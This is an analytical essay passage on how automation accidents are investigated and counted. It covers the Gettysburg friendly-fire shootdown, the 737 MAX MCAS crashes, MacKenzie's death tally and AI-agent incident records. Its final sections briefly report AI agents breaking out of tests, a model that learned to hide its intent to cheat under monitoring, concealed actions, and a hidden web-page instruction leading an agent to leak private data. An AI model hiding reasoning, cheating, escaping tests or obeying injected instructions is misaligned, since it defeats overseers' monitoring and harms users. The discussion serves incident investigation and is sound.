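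Ding explains why a particular flaw was still in the system when the accident happened, while Scharre asks how much harm a flaw can do, regardless of who left it there. So a military could adopt all of Ding's reforms and still want a person who can stop the weapon after its first mistake.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

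The ship had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles, which the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing at the group that night. Its Aegis system was one of the most modern in service, as TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out, but it was receiving poor information. The identification system had been failing intermittently for weeks, and the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its own radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

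The people on duty on Gettysburg didn't know that the identification system was not working. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed the two jets as "unknown". Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misread correct data, they had incomplete data and took a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. A display that distinguished "no reply" from "identification not working" would have shown them that the system had failed.

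The captain decided to fire, as the captain of Vincennes had. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Other jets could have identified themselves by radio, and one crew radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. In Scharre's account, a semi-autonomous weapon stops after one mistake because its operator sees the result, but Gettysburg's crew did not understand the result of the first shot in time to prevent the second.

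The case supports Ding as well. The Navy found that the identification fault extended beyond Gettysburg and beyond cruisers, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. Yet the official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. Training did matter, since the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, but the summary doesn't mention the equipment or that software was involved.

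### Later cases, and what secrecy hides

On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), a statement by the US command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. Later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot who was responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, though US officials had not publicly confirmed this. The incident was therefore probably not an automation failure, although CENTCOM's statement had made it sound like another accident with a missile battery.

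The United States lost an F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. This could mean that a computer misidentified the F-16, that a pilot made a wrong judgement, or that a pilot trusted a computer's misidentification.

Militaries have reason to withhold the kind of second-by-second recordings that civil aviation investigators publish, because a detailed account of how a ship mistook friendly forces for an enemy would help an enemy pass as friendly. Of the four reports on the Truman group's accidents, the Navy censored the one on Gettysburg most heavily, including many of its conclusions. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reports continuing concerns about the stability of the Aegis display software and the reliability of the ships' main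 radar in *Aegis Modernization Program*, but its fuller assessment of March 2025 is classified.

Sometimes no data was recorded. The Patriot system had no built-in recorder in 1991, and US commanders chose not to attach external recorders because they feared that doing so might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and the data revealed the clock error.

Most cases that become public involve a lost aircraft or deaths. Near misses usually stay secret, as does the number of times crews overruled the computer, rightly or wrongly. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate how often automated identification fails or whether crews make it safer.

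## How investigators find causes: the Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation investigators publish enough detail for outsiders to analyse the same crash by several methods and compare the results. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes suit such a comparison well because the same software pushed the plane's nose down in both. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

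### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests and analysis suggested that the new engines would make the control column too light near a stall to meet the regulations. To fix this, it added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand, the flaps are up and the angle of attack is high. It also made the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

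Pilots can raise the nose in two ways. Pulling the control column moves panels on the back edge of the stabiliser. Switches on the column drive an electric motor that tilts the whole stabiliser. Pilots call this trimming. If the stabiliser has tilted too far, pulling the column can't make up for it. Two cutout switches disconnect the motor, and the pilots then have to trim by turning a wheel.

MCAS moved the stabiliser with the same motor that the pilots' trim switches used. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.27 degrees a second until it reached the limit Boeing set. A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switches, but this also reset MCAS, which could start again five seconds later.

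The limit was originally 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. This reduced the number of uncorrected activations needed to reach the end of the stabiliser's travel from seven to two.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. They assumed that pilots would react within about three seconds and use trim to undo the whole movement each time. If a pilot instead undoes only 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, the first activation takes the stabiliser to 2.5 degrees and the correction brings it back to 1.0. The second activation takes it to 3.5 and, after another correction, the third takes it to the limit of its travel.

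Boeing's decision to use one sensor rested on the same assumption. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category that allows one failure per 100,000 flight hours. The next category, "hazardous", allows one per 10 million. Over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, the 737 fleet had recorded 25 stall warnings around takeoff, or one per 9.6 million hours, mostly because of bad angle-of-attack readings. A single sensor was therefore about a hundred times better than "major" required, but not quite good enough for "hazardous", which generally means using two.

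Boeing had tested the rating in a simulator, but according to the Indonesian investigators, the stabiliser never moved the full 2.5 degrees in these tests, and the pilots did not face the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

### The two flights

On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a second-hand sensor that read 21 degrees too high. A repair shop in Florida had probably calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times in three minutes and 40 seconds before the crew used the cutout switches. They landed safely. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit had recognised the problem, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

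Flight 610 took off in the same aircraft the next morning with a different crew. For more than five minutes the captain trimmed against MCAS and kept control. He then handed the aircraft to the first officer without mentioning the trimming. In the table, a lower trim value means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down. The trim value was 5.4 at the start.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down movement | Trim value | First officer's correction |
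|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds in all |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ends | | |

The force on the control column reached 103 pounds. The regulations allow for 75, and only briefly.

On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor failed soon after takeoff. According to the NTSB, a bird had most likely hit it. MCAS triggered four times. This crew did use the cutout switches, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, and they apparently reconnected the trim motor shortly before the final dive.

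MCAS repeatedly applied one fixed rule to a false reading. The House committee describes the Lion Air pilots as fighting MCAS, which undid their commands more than 20 times, but the software had no goal of opposing them and did not represent what they wanted. A press of the trim switch was only a signal to stop and reset. After the crew of the earlier flight disconnected the motor, MCAS did not look for another way to lower the nose, which Omohundro would expect a machine with a goal to do.

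### A chain of events

The most common way to analyse an accident is to write it as a chain, in which each event would not have happened without the one before. For Lion Air 610, the chain might look like this:

1. A repair shop calibrates a sensor wrongly.
2. A mechanic fits it, and his test does not reveal the error.
3. The next crew lands safely but doesn't report the stall warning or the use of the cutout switches.
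4. Engineers in Jakarta clean a connector and flush the air-pressure lines, which does not cure the fault, and release the aircraft.
5. The false reading triggers MCAS.
6. The captain hands over control without explaining the problem.
7. The first officer trims too little, and the aircraft dives.

This chain of causes is useful because each link is specific and suggests a fix. The mechanic's test should have caught the error. He did not record the readings, and the photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft.

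But the first four links have no counterpart on Ethiopian 302, where a bird strike probably took their place. Perfect repairs and maintenance reports would therefore have prevented only one of the two crashes. The chain also hides a loop between links 5 and 7, where the pilots' corrections reset MCAS and allowed it to act again. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, points out that event chains can hardly represent feedback. She adds that the choice of events is subjective, except for the physical events just before the loss.

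The official reports on Ethiopian 302 show how much it matters which events investigators call causes. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, named MCAS and the false sensor reading as the probable cause. The NTSB wanted to add the crew's inadequate trimming and control of engine thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from France's accident bureau, the BEA, lists a whole chain in one line: a damaged sensor, inappropriate crew actions, MCAS, loss of control and impact. The NTSB and the Ethiopians also disagreed about what had damaged the sensor, but their main dispute was over which links in the chain to call causes, and the chain itself provides no rule for deciding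 that.

### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes by the people closest to the accident, such as pilots and mechanics. Others, called latent conditions, are weaknesses that designers or managers created earlier, sometimes years before the accident.

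The fault on Lion Air 610 got past at least five layers of protection: the repair shop's final test, the mechanic's test, the previous crew's report, the repair in Jakarta and the pilots' own diagnosis. If each layer missed one fault in ten, independently of the others, one fault in 100,000 would get through all five.

These layers did not fail independently, because one missing warning weakened three of them. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a warning when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air hadn't bought. Boeing discovered this after the MAX entered service, decided it was not a safety problem and left the fix for a later update. With the warning, the previous crew would probably have reported a sensor disagreement, the engineers in Jakarta would have known where to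 look, and the pilots of flight 610 would have had a better idea of what was wrong. If those three layers always fail together, the fault gets through once in 1,000 times, a hundred times more often than if they failed independently.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The objection is fair against the image of cheese slices but less fair against Reason's theory, in which a latent condition, such as the missing warning, can weaken several defences at once.

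The model fits the trim switches less well. An investigator would naturally count trimming as a defence, and it did work as one when the pilot pressed the switch for long enough. A short press stopped MCAS for a few seconds, after which it started again from a worse position. Whether trimming helped therefore depended on how the pilot and the software affected each other, which a row of separate slices doesn't show.

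### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Investigators start from a constraint that somebody should have enforced. Here it might be that software must not push the nose down unless the aircraft is actually close to a stall. Using CAST, the procedure for applying STAMP to accidents, they then ask who could have enforced the constraint, what each of them did, and why it made sense to them. Leveson explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that managers and regulators are controllers too. Like pilots and computers, they issue instructions, rely on feedback and can have a wrong model of what they control.

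The control structure for the MAX starts with the FAA, the US regulator. It controls Boeing through rules and certificates, and learns about the design largely from Boeing's documents. Boeing's managers set goals for the engineers, who control the aircraft through its design. Boeing also influences pilots through manuals and training requirements, while airlines direct their pilots and mechanics. At the bottom, the pilots and MCAS both control the stabiliser. The table shows a CAST analysis of Lion Air 610 based on the findings of the official inquiries.

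| Controller | Unsafe control action | What the controller assumed |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Certified the MAX and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Its specialists may not have known that the limit was now 2.5 degrees |
| Boeing's managers | Sought an aircraft that needed no new simulator training | Pilots would not meet MCAS in normal operation |
| Boeing's engineers | Let one sensor trigger MCAS repeatedly | Pilots would quickly undo each movement |
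| Lion Air and its maintenance company | Released an aircraft with a misaligned sensor | The repairs had worked |
| Captain | Handed over without describing the trimming | Unknown, perhaps that the need for it was obvious |
| First officer | Trimmed too briefly and did not use the cutout switches | The warnings seemed to point to unreliable airspeed |
| MCAS | Moved the stabiliser nose-down in ordinary flight | The angle of attack was 21 degrees higher than it was |

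The bottom rows show a conflict that the other two methods miss. The pilots and MCAS were both controlling the stabiliser, and neither had an adequate model of the other. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, and the software could not detect that they disagreed with its commands. Similarly, at Überlingen, an air traffic controller and a collision warning system directed the same aircraft, and neither had information about the other's instructions.

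The problem in the top row was feedback. After Boeing raised the limit, it told FAA test pilots and updated one description of the system, but it did not update the safety assessment of the stabiliser.

| Cause | Chain of events | Layered defences | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misaligned sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The missing warning | Easily missed, because nothing happened | Yes | Yes |
| Corrections that reset MCAS | Each correction, but not the loop | Not clearly | Yes |
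| The assumption about pilots' reactions | Only if the chain starts years earlier | Yes, as a latent condition | Yes |
| The aim of avoiding simulator training | Only if the chain starts years earlier | Possibly | Yes |
| Which cause mattered most | No | No | No |

CAST finds more causes but requires more evidence. A flight recorder can show how long a pilot pressed a switch, but investigators need other evidence to learn why a manager set a target. The seven controllers were also not equally important, though a reader may conclude that they were because the table lists an unsafe action beside each one. A second sensor would probably have made the captain's poor handover harmless, whereas a perfect handover would have left the same fault in every other MAX. CAST also needs a rule for where to stop. The table ends with the FAA, but it could include rows for Congress and Boeing's competition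 with Airbus.

### What the inquiries found about Boeing and the FAA

According to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*, the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, from Boeing's assumptions about pilots to the crew's handling of the emergency. They found that the first officer struggled to find the right checklist, and that his training records already described problems with handling the aircraft. They also found that the FAA had not supervised Boeing enough. Since 2009, the FAA had let selected Boeing employees do some of the certification work on its behalf.

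The House committee looked further into the companies and offices involved. It held five hearings, conducted about two dozen interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment" among its main findings. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that this might be true, but argued that the regulations were inadequate if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

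The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be careful with the report's judgements about motives. But the Indonesian investigators, who had no part in American politics, also found that Boeing had not submitted the required documents and that the FAA had not noticed.

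Kroll and colleagues give an example of how commercial pressure affected the engineering. Boeing told regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, so the system's record in the tanker provided little evidence that the MAX version was safe, much as Ariane 4's record provided little evidence about Ariane 5.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

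The MAX was out of service worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking company. The FAA let it return in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that a pilot can't hold the nose up with the column. Boeing also made the sensor warning work on every aircraft and added MCAS to the manuals, and the FAA required simulator training. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who certify designs on its behalf.

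The limits on MCAS are the strongest of these changes because they work whether the sensor fault comes from a bird strike, a bad repair or something nobody has thought of. Training is weaker because it still relies on a pilot diagnosing the problem correctly while several alarms are going off.

### Whether investigators find what they look for

In her 2004 paper, Leveson warns that a model of accidents can act as a filter, leading investigators to consider only certain kinds of events. This must also apply to STAMP. An investigator who assumes that every accident is a failure of control will find inadequate control at every level.

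One reply is to test the methods on a problem whose answer the analysts don't know. Leveson describes such a test at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts studied it with HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation. They recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Another team, which knew nothing about the fire, then studied the same plant with STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance. The researchers found that the two analyses differed most in what the HAZOP team had left out. The test covered only one plant, and Leveson is not neutral about her own method, but this is much better evidence than a method's inventor using it to explain an accident that everyone already understands.

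The two MAX crashes allow a rougher test of the three methods. An analysis of Lion Air 610 should have produced recommendations that would have prevented the crash of Ethiopian 302. Better sensor calibration, the obvious remedy for the first link in the chain, would not have prevented it, and Boeing's instructions to pilots, which addressed the last link, were not enough. A second sensor or a limit on repeated activations would probably have worked. All three methods can lead to these fixes if the investigator asks why one false reading could move the tail, a question that is hard to skip when using CAST.

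Investigators' national interests, as well as their methods, may affect which causes they emphasise. The Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the NTSB belongs to the country that builds the 737, which could explain why the NTSB put more emphasis on the crew. The French position is harder to explain by national interest, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, yet its investigators agreed with the Americans that the crew's actions had contributed.

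### Hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a little-known war and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they had learned.

The need to use the cutout switches was harder for the Lion Air crew to see than it is for readers who know about MCAS. The switches are part of the checklist for a stabiliser that keeps moving by itself. On flight 610, the stabiliser moved for a few seconds, stopped when the captain trimmed, and moved again after a pause. The stall warning may have drowned out the sound of the turning trim wheel. The messages on the displays concerned speed and altitude, so the first officer was looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, while air traffic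 control gave the crew eight heading changes.

Leveson makes the same point about an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. The operators did not respond to alarms and kept heating a reactor that was already too hot. But they expected alarms during a restart, they had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and the plant's designers also believed a runaway reaction was impossible.

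The Ethiopian crew knew more about MCAS than the Lion Air crew. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading because Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators required airlines to pass on these instructions but did not require formal training. The NTSB was probably right that better control of thrust and trim would have saved the aircraft, but that does not show how many ordinary crews would have managed it within six minutes.

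Engineers also deserve some allowance for hindsight. The 25 earlier stall warnings were spread over 17 years, on aircraft where a false reading could not trigger MCAS, so they were a less clear signal at the time than they seem now.

Hindsight is a poor defence, though, when the danger was recorded at the time. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations often know about the danger before a disaster and fail to act, and the MAX case supports this. The House report describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

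## What collections of accidents show, and what they cannot show

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and investigators explained them in great detail. But two crashes can't show how common their causes are. To find that out, researchers have to collect many accidents, sort them by cause and count them, and the result depends heavily on which accidents they collect.

### A count of deaths

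In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count every computer-related accidental death worldwide up to the end of 1992. He first published the count in 1994. Most cases came from a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann and his readers collected press reports of computer mishaps. Where he could, MacKenzie checked the cases against an official inquiry or an independent investigation.

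He counted pacemakers, industrial robots and any other programmable electronic device as computers. He included a death if the computer had played an important part in causing it, even if the computer had worked as designed and somebody had misunderstood it. He left out civilians who died near the targets of computerised weapons, but he included the deaths on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, because the ship's crew had misidentified the plane. When the evidence was poor, he usually kept the case and marked it as doubtful.

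| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Share | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 988, plus "tens" | 92% | Iran Air 655, with 290 deaths |
| Physical faults and interference | 48 | 4% | A series of US military helicopter crashes, with 22 |
| Software error | 30 | 3% | The Scud attack at Dhahran, with 28 |
| Too little information | 9 | 1% | Sudden acceleration of cars, with perhaps 2 |

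The shares leave out the deaths recorded only as "tens", which were among cancer patients in North Staffordshire, England. From 1982 to 1991, hospital staff there corrected radiation doses by hand, unaware that their new software already made the same correction. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation, but many of those who died would have died anyway, so nobody could say exactly how many deaths the error caused.

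MacKenzie put the total number of deaths at 1,100 ± 1,000. A stricter definition would exclude most of them, and he thought that counting missing cases might roughly double the total. Martin, who reviewed the book, found the existing definition already narrow because it left out deaths from computerised weapons that worked as intended and from the manufacture of computers.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that problems in human-computer interaction are the main danger, because three air disasters account for 816 of the 1,075 deaths. These are Iran Air 655, a sightseeing flight that hit a mountain in Antarctica in 1979, and a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983 because its autopilot was following the compass instead of the navigation system. Without these three, the share for human-computer interaction falls to 66% and the share for software rises to 12%.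 The software figure is just as sensitive to a single event, since only two deaths would have been attributed to software if the Scud had landed in the desert.

Many cases could also be classified differently. MacKenzie classified Dhahran as a software error, but added that the Army's assumptions about running times and the late delivery of the correction also mattered. He put the Air Inter crash near Strasbourg under human-computer interaction, but someone who blamed the two-digit display could call it a design error. His conclusion that technical faults alone rarely kill people is safer than any of the percentages, because it doesn't require each death to have one cause.

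### A count of software errors

Robyn Lutz examined 209 potentially serious software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. They came most often from a difference between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from a misunderstanding of how the software connected with the rest of the system. Errors that could not have endangered the spacecraft tended to have other causes.

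Lutz's findings don't contradict MacKenzie's, because Lutz studied only software errors, on spacecraft with no crew who could become confused, while MacKenzie studied only deaths. The losses of Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander killed nobody, so MacKenzie would not have counted them even if they had happened before 1993. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that US medical regulators traced 7.7% of 3,140 medical device recalls to faulty software, and that nearly 80% of those software faults were introduced when somebody modified the program. The share of failures attributed to software therefore depends on whether one counts deaths, recalls or errors found in testing.

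### How often pilots misread the automation

Aviation has better data. In 1996 an FAA team reviewed accidents, incidents and confidential reports from pilots. The team found incorrect settings in 28% of reports, improper use of systems in 15% and lack of mode awareness in 6% (Gawron 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). The last figure is probably too low, because pilots can't report mode changes they never noticed. The categories also overlap. A crew that enters a value meant for another mode has made an incorrect setting because it lacked mode awareness, and both problems may come from poor training.

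The FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) updated that review with 29 findings and 18 recommendations. Its working group coded accidents, major incidents, pilots' voluntary reports and observations of normal flights, with separate categories for selecting the wrong mode, insufficient knowledge and errors in manual handling. NPR's *Air Safety On Autopilot?* reports the group's preliminary findings that pilots' insufficient knowledge of the automation played a part in nearly half of the accidents, and manual flying errors in a majority.

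The observations of normal flights make these figures much more useful. Safety auditors had watched thousands of flights that ended normally, and on one in four of them the pilots made a manual flying error. Suppose that exactly half of the accident flights had such an error. Then the risk on a flight with an error, divided by the risk on a flight without one, is

**(0.50 / 0.25) ÷ (0.50 / 0.75) = 3**

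A manual flying error would therefore be associated with three times the risk of an accident, although nearly all flights with such an error still land safely. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the error, because investigators search harder for mistakes after a crash than an auditor does on a routine flight, and because bad weather can cause both the error and the accident.

NPR gives no such comparison for gaps in knowledge, so "nearly half of the accidents" is hard to interpret. If nearly half of all crews had the same gaps, the gaps might not make accidents more likely. Gaps that common are plausible, since most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study lacked some knowledge of their autopilot.

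### More automation, fewer crashes

Whatever problems automation brings, flying has become much safer while automation has increased. Airbus sorts airliners into four generations. Its statistics, averaged over the life of each generation, give roughly these rates:

| Generation | Typical flight deck | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and simple autopilots | 3 |
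| Second, from 1964 | More capable autopilots and autothrottles | 0.7 |
| Third, from 1980 | Screens, and computers that follow a programmed route | 0.2 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Computers that also keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.1 |

The FAA and the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) both credit automation with a significant part of the improvement. They are very likely right, but the table doesn't show how large that part is. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control, training and ground proximity warnings all improved in the same decades. Older generations of aircraft also often end up with airlines that have less money for maintenance and training.

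The difference in owners could produce a similar trend by itself. For example, well-funded airlines might have 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and poorly funded ones 1.0, whatever type of aircraft they fly. If poorly funded airlines make 60% of the flights on an old type, its rate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.64. If they make 10% of the flights on a new type, its rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19. The new type looks more than three times as safe, even though automation has no effect on safety in this example.

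The accident record of each aircraft generation also depends on how the generations are defined. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation because it lacks the full protections of the fourth, so the third generation's record includes two crashes that began with flight control software.

New kinds of accident can also go unnoticed when the total falls. If automation prevented 60 of every 100 accidents and caused five new ones, the total would fall to 45, and automation would have caused 11% of them. Automation can therefore save many lives even as the share of accidents involving it grows. To isolate the effect of one automated feature, researchers would have to compare similar airlines on similar routes, with and without it.

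### What zero cases can show

None of MacKenzie's entries describes a machine that pursued a goal against its operators. Eleven of the deaths involved industrial robots, and in every case the worker was within reach of a robot that still had power. The absence of rogue machines from past accidents does not show that they will never cause one.

Statisticians have a simple rule for the number of cases behind such a claim. Suppose that a share p of all accidents is of a certain kind. The chance that n independent accidents include none of that kind is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

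**(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n**

| Cases examined, with no event | Upper limit by the rule 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

MacKenzie's list has 34 entries, eight of them with too little information to classify. If each of the other 26 is treated as one accident, the list can't exclude a rogue-machine share of about 11%. The sample size should be the number of accidents rather than the 1,075 deaths, which would give 0.3%. The 290 people on Iran Air 655, for example, died in one accident, so their deaths count as one piece of evidence about its cause.

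Even a low upper limit on the rate of an event can allow many events. Say a company runs an AI agent on 10,000 test tasks and it never tries to get around a restriction. The upper limit on the rate of attempts is 0.03%. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks, the test results are compatible with up to 3,000 attempts.

### When the next system is different

The rule works only if future cases resemble past ones. Past autopilots could not form plans against their operators, so they do not resemble machines that can. One would expect a record of zero rogue autopilots whether machines that can plan never turn against people or often do. The record is therefore not evidence for either view, and another hundred million flight hours with such autopilots would not change that.

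The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows that a clean safety record may not carry over even to a similar machine. It could treat a patient with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays, which needed about 100 times as much current and a metal target in the beam's path. If the operator entered the settings in a particular way, a software error made the machine use the strong current without the target. MacKenzie counts two deaths from this. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that the previous model, the Therac-20, had the same error but had never given anybody an overdose, because separate hardware blocked the beam. The makers left that hardware out of the Therac-25, having treated the older machine's record as evidence that the software was safe.

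MacKenzie suspected that computers had killed fairly few people because designers distrusted them, kept them out of the most critical jobs and surrounded them with interlocks and backups. If people come to trust computers and remove these protections, the past record will no longer apply. He called this a self-negating prophecy.

The problem of unlike cases affects the rogue-machine explanation more than the complexity explanation. AI agents still have specifications, interfaces, human supervisors and companies with deadlines, so the causes of past accidents can recur with them. The record therefore gives good reason to expect complexity accidents with AI agents. It provides almost no evidence on whether rogue-machine accidents will also occur, and that lack of evidence is not a reason to think they will. Evidence on that question has to come from experiments and from the behavior of AI agents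 themselves, such as those that broke out of their tests in 2026.

### What never reaches the collection

Before anybody can count an accident, somebody has to notice it, report it and find its cause. The National Research Council cites a government study of more than 1,000 medical device failures. Over a third could have caused death or serious injury, yet only 1% had been reported to the regulator.

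Collections of accidents miss some causes more often than others, which makes the gaps more misleading. A broken part often survives a crash, but a software error or stray radio signal usually leaves no physical trace. Suppose that broken parts and software errors each cause 100 accidents, and investigators identify 90 of the broken parts and 30 of the software errors. Software errors would then make up 25% of the identified causes, even though they caused half of the accidents. Investigators may also assign blame unevenly. MacKenzie quotes the software safety specialist Martyn Thomas, who suggested that they are more than twice as likely to blame a pilot who died in the crash than one who survived.

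News value distorts the numbers in the other direction. When MacKenzie checked his cases with robot makers and British safety inspectors, he found that the newsletter had somewhat overreported deaths from robots, because the press liked such stories. It had greatly underreported deaths from other automated machinery, which appeared to kill considerably more people. The press may well favor stories about rogue AI over stories about badly configured databases in the same way. But an agent that successfully concealed its actions would not appear in any collection.

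### Better records for AI agents

Much of the public data on AI incidents comes from voluntary databases, which rarely contain what an investigator would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that these databases usually omit the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons and plans, because developers consider it sensitive. At the time, a draft European code already asked companies for the "root cause" of serious incidents, but nobody had described how to find one or what information that would require.

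One proposal is to sort the causes of accidents involving AI agents into three types. System factors come from how the agent was developed, and include its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, for example an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. One incident can involve all three. For example, an agent may send a user's private data to a stranger because it was misled by hidden instructions on a web page, which its developers had failed to filter out.

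To tell these causes apart, investigators would need three kinds of record:

- activity logs, including the user's requests and the agent's reasoning
- documentation of the system, and access to it
- information about the tools the agent used

Some of this would go into the incident report. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the rest and hand it over if investigators asked.

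These records would also help investigators distinguish a confused agent from one working against its operators, although the chain of thought doesn't reliably reveal an agent's intentions. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Access to the system is therefore especially valuable, because investigators could rerun the agent with different obstacles.

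The three types will overlap, as MacKenzie's did. Ezell and colleagues say that a badly chosen reward can count as a system factor or a contextual one. They also list unintended goals, such as seeking power, among the possible side effects of a learning method. An agent that had turned against its operators could therefore be classified under "learning methods", as could a chatbot that flatters its users. A database should record the sequence of actions as well as the label, because the label alone would not distinguish the two cases.

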